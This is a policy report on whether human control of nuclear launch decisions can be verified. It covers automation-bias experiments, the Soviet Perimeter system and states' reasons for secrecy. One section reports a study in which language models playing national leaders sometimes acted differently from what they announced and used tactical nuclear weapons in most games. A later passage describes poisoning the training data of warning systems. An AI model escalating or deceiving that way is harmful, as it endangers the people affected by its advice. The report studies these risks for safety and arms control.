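In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

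| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The middle row is the most useful for judging human control, because a human check matters most when the machine is wrong. Cadets who could see the evidence still deferred to the machine about one time in twelve. That is less than half the public's rate, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

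The bottom row probably exaggerates distrust. Because advice was assigned at random, about half of it was correct, so 44% of all rounds would be almost nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected good advice that often. More likely, most of them had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change, which the researchers would have counted as a rejection. Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

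It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Military training is one possibility, but three years passed between the two surveys, and the cadets were volunteers who received a small course bonus. The experiment could not measure the opposite automation error, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an early-warning system misses a real attack.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true. But it matters for a pledge of human control, because it means an officer's resistance to a bad alert depends partly on what the officer has heard about the system. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An inspector might be able to find such an instruction, because it would be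 written down.

Experienced professionals make these errors too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then with an AI's estimates after a two-week break. They had a time limit for half the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but the researchers also recorded a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that wrong AI advice overturned an assessment the expert had previously got right. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

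Time pressure did not make these reversals more common in the pathology experiment, but it did make the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time. Other studies have found both more and less reliance on automation under time pressure. It is too early to assume that a nuclear crisis must push everyone towards accepting the machine's answer.

Trusting a computer too much or too little can lead to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two incidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification, along with an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but that the crew rejected its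 output under extreme stress, so a rule always to distrust the computer would not have saved the passengers.

### How far the experiments apply to nuclear warning

None of the people in these experiments was on nuclear warning duty, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They also all looked at the aircraft or the tissue and formed their own opinion before the AI gave its advice, so the independent-evidence claim was true by design. The standard measure of automation bias counts how often people abandon a correct judgement of their own, and a warning officer who learns of an attack from the software has no earlier judgement to abandon. That officer could depend on the machine considerably more than a cadet looking at a picture of an aircraft, but these experiments cannot show how much more.

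A reliable warning system may also make the people who check it more prone to error. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a missile-warning system had correctly reported no attack every day for a decade, it is hard to predict how officers would treat its first alarm. They might believe it because of the system's long record, or find it so strange that they suspect a fault.

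In the experiments, people who could check a machine's advice still sometimes followed it when it was wrong, and how often they did so varied with their background and what they knew about the machine. This shows that having a person at the console does not guarantee human control, though not that officers would approve whatever the software told them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

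Payne, of King's College London, studied how AI models behave when they play national leaders. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns, as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of them the game's rule for random accidents had escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose to make a concession in any game.

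Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. All three models have since been superseded.

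Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show what a president would do in a crisis, or whether a president would follow a model's recommendation. An earlier study that Payne cites, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, did compare models with national security experts in a US–China scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive. But that comparison is only weak evidence of how a person and a model would act together. Payne's games suggest that a decision aid that gives cautious advice in an unhurried trial could give different advice under time pressure, so a check on human control should include tests with and without a deadline.

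### Two systems with a human in the loop

Some invented numbers show why the presence of a person is such a poor measure. Suppose that a warning system produces one false attack alert every ten years, or 0.1 a year on average. In one command centre the officers see only the system's own assessment, work under severe pressure and accept 90% of false alerts as real. In another they have an independent check and accept 10%. The rate of false acceptances is the rate of false alerts multiplied by the share that officers accept:

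- without the independent check, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 a year, or about one every 11 years
- with the independent check, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years

If the false alerts arrive at random, the chance of accepting at least one in 30 years is about 93% in the first centre and 26% in the second. The president would still have to decide whether to launch, but that decision would be based on a warning of an attack that was not happening.

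Both centres have a human in the loop, so an inspector who only confirmed that an officer was at the console would rate them the same, even though one is nine times as likely as the other to pass on a false alarm in any given year. The 90% figure is far higher than any error rate in the experiments. It represents officers who have nothing to compare the alert with, a situation the experiments did not test.

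The same arithmetic supports an argument for automation. Suppose a better AI filter reduced false alerts to one every 100 years. Officers who accepted 90% of them would then pass on 0.009 false alerts a year, slightly fewer than the officers with the independent check and the old filter. A government could truthfully say that more automation had made its system safer.

Outsiders would find it very hard to check that statement, because false alerts are rare and governments seldom publish them. Even the government could not learn much from ten years without a false alert. The chance of seeing none in that time is 37% if they average one every ten years, and 90% if they average one every 100 years, so it would be unsurprising in either case. Confidence in the filter would therefore have to come mainly from tests with simulated data.

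The calculation also leaves out real attacks. Officers with an independent check might dismiss a real warning if the second source missed the missiles or disagreed with the first. A government that fears a surprise attack will count that as a failure too, so it may refuse to promise a demanding check.

### The dispute over what "human control" means

Governments have discussed human control since 2014 in talks on autonomous weapons, mostly with conventional weapons in mind. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that people keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. A 2024 United Nations report on the talks listed what a human operator should be able to do, such as exercise judgement, limit where and for how long a weapon operates, change its mission, and switch it off. Some of these abilities do not apply to nuclear weapons. Nobody can switch off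 a ballistic missile in flight, so people have to exercise control before launch.

Su and colleagues find general agreement in these talks that control means a person can intervene, but little agreement on how. Britain argues that human involvement will vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The United States largely avoids the word "control" and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because "human in the loop" suggests that a person continuously guides a weapon until it hits, which is often impossible. Yet the United States used "human in the loop" in its nuclear pledge, so a diplomat from another country could fairly ask whether the phrase means something stricter there.

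Russia objects that "meaningful human control" has no legal definition. Su and colleagues report that Russia also considers it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". The missing definition is a practical problem for inspection because two honest inspectors could watch the same officer approve the same alert and disagree about whether the officer's control was meaningful.

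None of the four claims uses that word, which answers part of Russia's complaint. The launch-order and succession claims are either true or false. The independent-evidence and refusal claims are matters of degree, because somebody has to decide how separate a second source must be and how many minutes are enough. Russia would presumably resist these two claims if it applied its position on autonomous weapons to nuclear command.

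On nuclear weapons specifically, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, has sounded closer to the Western governments. He said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that even the AI tools being introduced for some routine operations had not been fully studied. This judgement is based on the present state of the technology, so it could change.

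Su and colleagues expect the lack of agreed definitions to keep holding back common standards. They suggest discussing human control in nuclear settings separately from the talks on autonomous weapons, and concentrating on specific functions and systems. This fits the view that a narrow, clear promise is better than a broad, vague one. Chris McGuire similarly reads the American pledge as a promise about who presses the button. An even narrower bill, introduced in the US Congress in 2023, would have barred the government from spending money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system".

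The main advantage of a narrow promise is that both sides can recognise a breach. A government can also make a narrow promise without exposing all its warning software to dispute. If the promise covers everything "critical to informing" a decision, a state accused of cheating can reply with its own definition of "critical", and the accusation will damage relations without settling whether the state cheated.

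The drawback is that a state can keep a narrow promise while the danger grows elsewhere. Both command centres in the worked example could keep a promise that only a human may order a launch. Saltini and Pan, whom Su and colleagues quote, go further, arguing that human-control commitments without benchmarks and governance frameworks offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself. They have said in closed meetings that stressing human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

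The narrow version of the promise is still the better starting point for verification. Two rivals could write the launch-order and succession claims into an agreement without settling what "meaningful" means. The independent-evidence and refusal claims matter at least as much for preventing a mistaken launch, but they need numbers and procedures, such as a second sensor route that bypasses the AI or a minimum time for assessing a warning. Governments could adopt these as standards for their own forces and describe them to each other, but an inspector could confirm only part of what they described.

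## What outsiders can learn without a state's help

Without inspections, anyone who wants to test the four claims has to work from outside. A foreign government can use its own satellites, radars and intercepts, which negotiators call national technical means. Researchers can buy commercial satellite images. Both can read what the state they are watching publishes and talk to its former officers.

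| Source | What it can reveal | Claims it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radars | Silos, launchers, antennas, missile tests | Succession, if a backup launch system needs its own hardware | Cannot show what a computer does |
| Intercepted signals | Which posts exchange messages, and how fast | Launch order and succession, during a test | Encryption; a person and a program can send the same message |
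| Budgets and contracts | That a military is buying an AI tool, and from whom | Independent evidence | Secret budget lines and vague labels |
| Testimony to legislatures | Policy and commanders' plans | Mostly independent evidence | Officials keep the details for closed sessions |
| Audit reports | Delays, old equipment, divided responsibility | Launch order and independent evidence | Auditors mostly look for waste and delay |
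| Exercises | Who takes part and how long each step takes | Refusal | Staff know it is a drill |
| Military journals | What officers want or are arguing about | Succession and independent evidence | Many ideas never become systems |
| Defectors and retired officers | How a procedure works and why | All four | Faulty memory, personal motives, long delays |

### Why software is harder to see than missiles

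Outsiders are good at counting launchers. Kimball puts Russia and the United States at fewer than 800 strategic launchers each, China at about 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain at about 96 together. Remote observation can also correct official forecasts. The Nuclear Notebook, a regular survey of arsenals in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), uses commercial satellite images and other open sources to show that Russia's missile and bomber upgrades are well behind schedule. It also finds that a "significant" increase in Russia's non-strategic nuclear weapons, which US Strategic Command predicted five years earlier, has not happened so far.

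A state cannot have a working missile force without producing signs that outsiders can detect. A silo is a large concrete structure that takes months to build and cannot move, and satellites and radars can follow a missile test.

A software change that removes human control need not produce any sign visible to outsiders. Suppose a program in a command post waits for an officer to enter a code before it sends a launch message. A technician installs a new version that sends the message after five minutes even if no one enters the code. The building, antennas, staff and power supply stay the same. The message would also be the same, so even a rival who intercepted and decrypted it could not tell whether a person had approved it. Outsiders might see no sign of the change before a launch.

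Accurate pictures can also lead to bad guesses about what a state intends, because they don't show its leaders' plans. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes how Soviet satellites photographed American silos that stood close together under fairly thin cover. The Soviet high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be first-strike weapons.

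### What people and paper add

Retired officers can supply details that satellites cannot. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, collected interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for control systems in the Soviet missile forces, said that satellites would detect an American attack about 30 minutes before impact and that radars would confirm it about 14 minutes before. A launch decision took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. He thought this left enough time to retaliate even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide. Anyone testing the refusal claim would want these numbers, but they came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

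Exercises are easier to watch from abroad. Andrian Danilevich, a general who advised the chiefs of the Soviet General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that by 1981 the staff had noticed NATO becoming much more cautious about nuclear weapons in its exercises, and had come to think a war might stay conventional. But the most revealing moments of an exercise usually happen indoors. Burr and Savranskaya describe a 1972 exercise in which a general saw Leonid Brezhnev tremble as he was about to press a button and heard him ask his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

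Official doctrine can mislead in either direction. Danilevich said the Soviet threat to answer a single American nuclear weapon with full force was propaganda, although it was in official documents, and that the leaders would really have met to discuss what to do. Korobushin told the same researchers that the armed forces had never considered a limited response. A foreign analyst could not have told from the doctrine which account was right.

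### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Perimeter was meant to guarantee Soviet retaliation even if an American strike had killed the leadership. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a New York Times article, based a description of it on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials corroborated key details. In Blair's account it works in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switches the system on.
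2. Devices at the station watch for nearby nuclear explosions and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If they detect both, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The command rockets launch themselves and broadcast firing signals during a flight of about 30 minutes.
5. Nuclear missiles that receive the signal fire without any action by their own crews.

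Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated.

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) gives the team a much larger role. Its main source was Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter. In this version, the system shuts itself down if the line to the General Staff still works and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour. If the line is dead, the system passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a junior officer. Yarynich stressed that these people "can" launch, meaning they can also decline.

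Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, also told Thompson that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an ambiguous radar warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument for the design, which gives leaders a reason not to launch on a false alarm.

If Yarynich is right, Perimeter has a human in the loop, and the succession claim barely holds because the machine gives authority to a person. The independent-evidence and refusal claims look much weaker, because the officer would be underground with alarms sounding, a checklist to follow and no superior to consult. When asked, Yarynich said he did not know whether he would press the button in that position.

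### How long it took the West to find out

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, which had received its order from the radio station near Moscow. It relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The Americans had detected the most visible parts of Perimeter in operation without recognising them.

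The system entered service in 1985, according to Thompson. Korobushin described it to Hines in December 1992, a year after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Blair's article appeared in October 1993, almost nine years after the test. Hines and colleagues used their interviews in a 1995 study, but the public could not read it until 2009, when the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published a copy from which Pentagon reviewers had cut a few passages.

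Senior officials on both sides knew nothing about Perimeter. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it. James Woolsey, who ran the CIA when Blair's article came out, responded, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." The host of an interview with Thompson carried by KPBS (2009) said both men had thought the idea was a fantasy. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when Perimeter was created, said his own side had never told him about it.

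Shultz and Kvitsinsky could have negotiated a pledge of human control in good faith without either knowing about the system that mattered most to it. But American intelligence may have known about the system, since some US officials could confirm details for Blair by 1993.

### Where the accounts still conflict

The main dispute is about whether the Soviet Union ever deployed a trigger that could launch the command rockets without a person.

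| Witness | Role | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | The automatic system was in place and nobody had to push a button, but it stayed off until a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Former adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee | Once leaders released a safety block, sensors alone could launch the command rockets |
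| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Missile engineer who said he and his staff designed the trigger | The military leadership rejected the trigger, which "was never realized" |
| Danilevich | General Staff adviser | The Soviet Union built the command rockets but rejected fully automatic launch as too dangerous |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Former colonel who helped build Perimeter | A bunker crew made the final decision |

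Kataev's version comes from an interview summary in the blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010). All the others except Yarynich spoke to Hines and colleagues.

Surikov's account contradicts Korobushin's. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's recommendation. Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that the system was in place. Danilevich contradicted himself within one interview, saying first that a seismic signal would launch a command rocket and then that nobody had developed the idea in practice.

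The quality of the records makes this harder to resolve. Hines and colleagues wrote up the conversations with Korobushin and Surikov from notes. They preferred to interview people alone so that witnesses would not influence each other, but Kataev took part in Korobushin's interview.

Some of the witnesses may have been describing different designs. Yarynich said the high command had rejected several fully automatic systems before 1985, which fits Surikov's story. Korobushin's remark about the button could refer to the missile crews, whom Perimeter bypasses in every detailed account. If so, the Soviet Union built the command rockets, rejected the automatic trigger and left the last decision to the people in the bunker. This seems the most likely explanation, but it relies heavily on the testimony of Yarynich, who was proud of the system. Burr and Savranskaya leave the question open.

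Perimeter's present condition is even less clear. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quoted Thompson as saying it was still in place but on lower alert. Yarynich told Thompson that Russia was continually upgrading it. A later Russian news report, translated in the blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, announced its modernisation in the headline of an interview with a retired missile general. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Vladimir Putin urged officials that November to keep improving nuclear command and control, however advanced it already was. None of these statements shows whether a launch still depends on a decision by the bunker crew.

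### What Perimeter implies for finding automation now

The two missiles in the 1984 test would have followed the same paths whether or not an officer in the bunker had approved the order. Better analysis of the radar tracks might have revealed that one rocket was relaying commands to another. But even an analyst who understood the test perfectly would not have known whether the Soviet command rockets could launch without a person. The United States had command rockets too, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, and Hines told Danilevich that a person had to push a button to launch them.

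Perimeter needed special rockets, hardened silos and a buried antenna. A state that wanted a similar decision rule today might be able to run it on its existing computers and communication links and test it in a laboratory, which would leave much less for satellites to detect than in 1984.

That leaves people as the most promising source. Contractors, testers and maintenance staff all work on modern software, and any of them might talk, so a secret could come out faster than Perimeter did. But it would be unwise to count on this in a closed state. Outsiders took nine years to learn of Perimeter after its 1984 test. With the same delay, they would not learn of an automatic trigger installed in 2026 until 2035.

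### What American officials have disclosed about AI

The United States publishes far more about its nuclear command than its rivals do, and three statements by heads of Strategic Command show how quickly the command's language on AI has changed. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton said that AI and data analytics improve "our deterrence posture". In March 2025, in a statement Hays quotes, Cotton told the Senate that the command "will use" AI, needed data scientists, and saw opportunities to bring AI "into the nuclear systems architecture". In the command's 2026 posture statement, its annual written report to Congress, Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, called AI and machine learning "integral" and said they help interpret "vast data streams". In the passage Kimball quotes, he also linked this to a Pentagon effort to create an "AI-first" workforce.

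This is good evidence that Strategic Command uses AI for something important, but poor evidence about human control, because the passage does not identify the tools or where their results go. Staff might be using a language model to summarise intelligence reports, or a machine learning program might be ranking the warnings that reach the president. The reference to a workforce suggests ordinary staff work, while "vast data streams" would fit either. The 2022 pledge would clearly apply only to the second use.

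Budget documents do not resolve the ambiguity. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the Air Force requested $593.5 million to run Strategic Command's headquarters in fiscal 2026, up 13% from its request of $524.1 million the year before, and that Congress provided slightly more. The increase could have paid for AI or for many other things. Money for the nuclear systems themselves is elsewhere in the defence budget, spread across the services that operate them. A researcher would have to find the relevant software contracts one at a time, and would miss any in classified programmes.

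Audits and management reviews are more useful for showing where AI could be added. Hays, citing a Pentagon report on management challenges, notes that many NC3 components used analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. A machine learning program cannot run on an analogue circuit, so each replacement creates a place where one could later be added. Hays also cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, on the wider overhaul of military command and control that NC3 will have to fit into. According to the report's title, further progress "hinges on establishing a comprehensive framework". That finding concerns management and doesn't establish what any particular program is allowed to do.

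Hearings have a similar limit. In a transcript published by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), a senator asks for an update on the plan to modernise NC3 and says that Russian and Chinese weapons that could attack American satellites are "just the threats that we can discuss in this open setting". Congress can learn more in closed sessions, which helps it hold the Pentagon to account but gives Russia and China nothing to check.

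### Britain, France, Russia and China

Britain's 2022 pledge allows for AI in its strategic systems but does not specify where. Outsiders can learn more about succession from Britain's practice of giving submarine captains sealed letters, although the instructions in them are secret. France's 2022 pledge does not identify the software or procedures it covers. In both countries, researchers can at least put questions to the elected parliaments and public auditors that examine defence programmes.

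Outsiders know more about the Soviet command system of the 1980s than about Russia's today. In the early 1990s, former officers were unusually willing to talk to Americans, but that did not last. When Thompson raised Perimeter with Vladimir Dvorkin, a former missile forces official, in Moscow in 2009, the interview ended almost at once. Current official statements are largely general assurances about the "decisive role" of humans, though the missile commander admitted in 2024 that AI tools were entering some routine operations. That admission is relevant to the independent-evidence claim only if those operations feed into warning or planning.

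China is the hardest case. Satellite images can show its new silos, and its leaders have endorsed human control, but outsiders still have to infer who must approve a launch. China has not had a change of regime that left retired generals free to describe how the system works.

This unevenness can distort comparisons. Most public examples of AI in nuclear command come from the United States, which could mean that American forces are the most automated, but could equally reflect how much each government publishes. A Chinese analyst could quote Correll's "integral" as a sign that Washington is breaking its pledge, while an American analyst may have no comparable Chinese sentence to quote, whatever China's forces are doing.

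### Are open societies already transparent enough?

Outsiders can learn a lot about the United States, since its policies are public, Congress questions its commanders and journalists investigate its weapons. But the public record covers the rules much better than how the equipment and the people behave.

| Claim | What the public record shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Launch order | The president's sole authority; rules that require two people and split secret knowledge between them | How software handles the codes; how modern warhead locks work |
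| Succession | Backup command posts on the ground and in aircraft; past arrangements for commanders to retaliate if cut off | Whether any commander holds such authority now; what software does when links fail |
| Independent evidence | The use of two kinds of sensor; general plans for AI in warning and analysis | Which AI outputs reach the president, and whether officers also see the original data |
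| Refusal | Estimates of the time available; officers' right to question an illegal order | How often staff overrule software in exercises; how they fare afterwards |

The public record can also shrink. Hays notes that earlier editions of the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* gave more detail on how launch messages travel and the controls around them. There may be good security reasons for the change, but a rival who relied on the handbook to follow the launch-order claim now has less information.

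Even an accurate rule can give a false impression of what happens in practice. Thompson reports that in 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, ordered locks with numerical codes for every American nuclear weapon. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, resented the restriction and set all the codes to strings of zeros. By Thompson's account, the Defense Department did not find out until 1977. If that is right, the locks offered little protection against an unauthorised launch for years.

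American openness lets outsiders notice when a policy changes, as when the 2026 national report dropped the words "all actions critical to", and it makes a large deception riskier because more people would have to keep quiet. But a foreign government that read every public American document on nuclear command still could not confirm any of the four claims.

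## Why no state has offered a check

A real check that humans control launch decisions needs help from the state being checked, and no nuclear-armed state has offered any. Governments seldom explain why in public, so the evidence for their reasons comes partly from their votes and past behaviour and partly from analysts who study their forces.

### Disclosure could help an attacker

Secrecy is the most familiar explanation. In a 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani find that nuclear states have been "consistently reluctant" to disclose any details of their NC3. They also describe an attack that makes this reluctance easy to understand. Someone could corrupt the data used to train a machine learning system so that it ignores a particular threat, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis. An attacker who knew where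 the data came from would be much more likely to succeed.

An inspector often needs the same information an attacker would want. Testing the launch-order claim requires knowing where a state keeps the codes that make an order valid, and testing the independent-evidence claim requires a map of the routes by which warnings reach the leadership. An enemy could use either to plan a strike on the command system, and a country with few weapons would have the most to fear from such a strike.

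States keep some of this secrecy to protect an advantage rather than the system's safety. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, argues that states stay opaque about military AI because they hope to use it to get ahead of their rivals. It reproduces Alice Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources, which finds interest in AI for early warning, command decisions and targeting in all three.

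Governments have disclosed parts of their launch procedures without obvious harm. The public knows, for example, that American missile officers work in pairs and that British prime ministers write sealed letters to submarine captains. Secrecy is a strong reason not to hand over software or wiring diagrams, but a much weaker reason not to show that one particular step needs a person. Inspectors of nuclear warheads have worked on a similar problem, and some of their methods let them answer an agreed question about a secret object without revealing the rest.

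### Doubt may deter

A government may also want its enemies to be unsure what would happen after an attack. Britain is deliberately vague about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has any, so it could not let anyone inspect its launch procedures without abandoning that policy.

Similar doubt could surround automation. An enemy planning to kill a country's leaders in a surprise attack might hesitate if it suspected that a machine would retaliate in their place. In *Delegating Destruction*, a 2026 study of automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state might be deliberately vague about whether it has such a machine, much as Washington is about whether it would defend Taiwan. The state would get some of the deterrent effect of announcing the machine, with less diplomatic damage.

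A state that has promised human control can hardly make this argument openly, because the argument depends on others doubting the promise. The state also has better ways to make retaliation likely, such as submarines that can survive a first strike and a line of human successors. And an enemy that suspects a machine might respond by building its own. Still, the argument probably carries some weight with a government whose nuclear forces are vulnerable and whose leaders expect to be the first targets.

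### Software can change after the inspector leaves

Even if a state let inspectors read every line of its launch software, a technician could replace the program that evening and make their report out of date.

The United States and Russia have made a promise with this weakness before. In Moscow on 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic missiles would no longer be targeted. Most American missiles would hold no target coordinates, but the Minuteman III, whose guidance computer needed a target at all times, would be aimed at the open ocean. Russia and Britain made a similar pledge that February, and Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1998 that the United States and China would not target each other.

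Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel explained in *Scientific American* in 1997 that the detargeting pledge changed little militarily. Commanders could reload target coordinates within seconds. A Russian missile launched by accident with no target loaded would automatically return to its wartime target, so the pledge did not protect Americans even from an accidental launch.

The 1994 declaration included no way to check compliance, and it is hard to imagine a useful one. An inspector would have had to read the memory of a missile's guidance computer, which neither military was likely to allow. Even then, the inspection would have shown only where the missile was aimed at that moment, not where it would be aimed a minute later.

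The pledge did some good anyway. A Minuteman fired by accident would have landed in the sea, and two presidents had said publicly that their forces would no longer operate from day to day as if the other country were an enemy. The pledge also encouraged a false sense of safety. Clinton often told American audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children, but his government could not confirm this, and Russian officers could have retargeted the missiles in seconds.

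A promise of human control has the same flaw if the human step is only a software setting. A physical step is harder to remove in secret. To remove key-turning from American missile launches, for example, the Air Force would have to alter equipment at many sites, and many people would know about it.

Weapons inspections, like software checks, cannot guarantee that nothing will change after the inspectors leave. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and the host could add more after they left. Both governments accepted this because adding warheads across a whole force would take time and the other side might notice. A software check would need to make changes similarly slow or noticeable, for instance by keeping an unalterable record of the approved program so that a later inspection would expose a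 substitute. That would catch a lasting change but could miss a program that someone swapped in for an hour.

### Nobody has agreed what to inspect

Russia objects that human control has no legal definition, a problem others face too. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), told reporters in October 2026 that AI was spreading into early warning and reconnaissance and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

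The charity news service fundsforNGOs (2025) suggests that decades of partial automation may have made it hard for nuclear states to endorse complete human control. The source is weak, but the suggestion makes sense because radars have long filtered their own data.

Definitions are usually settled during negotiations. The Americans and Soviets who wrote the 1987 missile treaty chose its range limits, 500 and 5,500 kilometres, by agreement. Two governments could do the same for the launch-order claim. The lack of definitions is a good reason not to accept an inspection of "human control" in general, but it does not explain why nobody has proposed to define one narrow part of it.

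### A rival might give nothing in return

The first state to disclose how its nuclear command system works takes a risk, because its rivals may not reciprocate. At the United Nations in 2025, the three Western nuclear powers complained about one nuclear state's "significant and opaque build-up", evidently meaning China's. A government that believes this about a rival will not want to describe its own command system to that rival and receive only a public statement in return.

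Suppose, for illustration, that a government gains 3 points from seeing a rival's evidence and loses 2 by disclosing its own.

| | Rival discloses | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Government discloses | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 |
| Government does not | 3 | 0 |

The two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if they both disclose than if neither does, but each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither discloses.

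A state may fear that it will disclose information and get nothing back. Arms control negotiators deal with this by arranging exchanges in small steps, so that a side that holds back does not receive the next disclosure. A government could also offer to disclose only if its rival did the same, which would reveal very little if the rival refused. The fear is therefore a poor reason not to propose an exchange, even though it is a good reason not to disclose first.

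### Arms control is at a low point

New START, the last treaty capping the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball warns that without new limits, the United States and Russia could increase their forces for the first time in decades. Their diplomats are unlikely to agree to software inspections while they cannot agree to count missiles.

The timing does not fit very well, though. The three Western governments made their joint pledge in 2022, when New START was still in force, and did not propose a check. Biden and Xi did not propose one in 2024 either, and China had never been a party to the treaty. New START also did not cover launch software. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so cooperation was declining well before the treaty ended.

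The expiry makes a new arrangement harder to build, because American and Russian officials have lost a standing commission in which they could settle technical disputes. But a bad relationship can improve quickly. The 1987 treaty, with its intrusive inspections, came only four years after one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Geiss said that all five recognised nuclear powers helped fund the research centre on AI and security that UNIDIR opened in 2026. Funding it commits them to very little, but it shows that they have not all refused to discuss the subject.

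### Would a leader ever give up the decision?

Perhaps no check is needed, because leaders want to keep launch decisions for themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes roughly this view, arguing that political leaders will always decide whether nuclear weapons are used. It also cites section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement as barriers to automation, although neither prohibits it.

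Decent evidence supports the argument about leaders. In most accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet high command rejected a fully automatic trigger even though it feared a surprise attack that would kill the leadership. In their ORF commentary, Patil and Rawat see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the next few years, because its politicians guard their control of the weapons.

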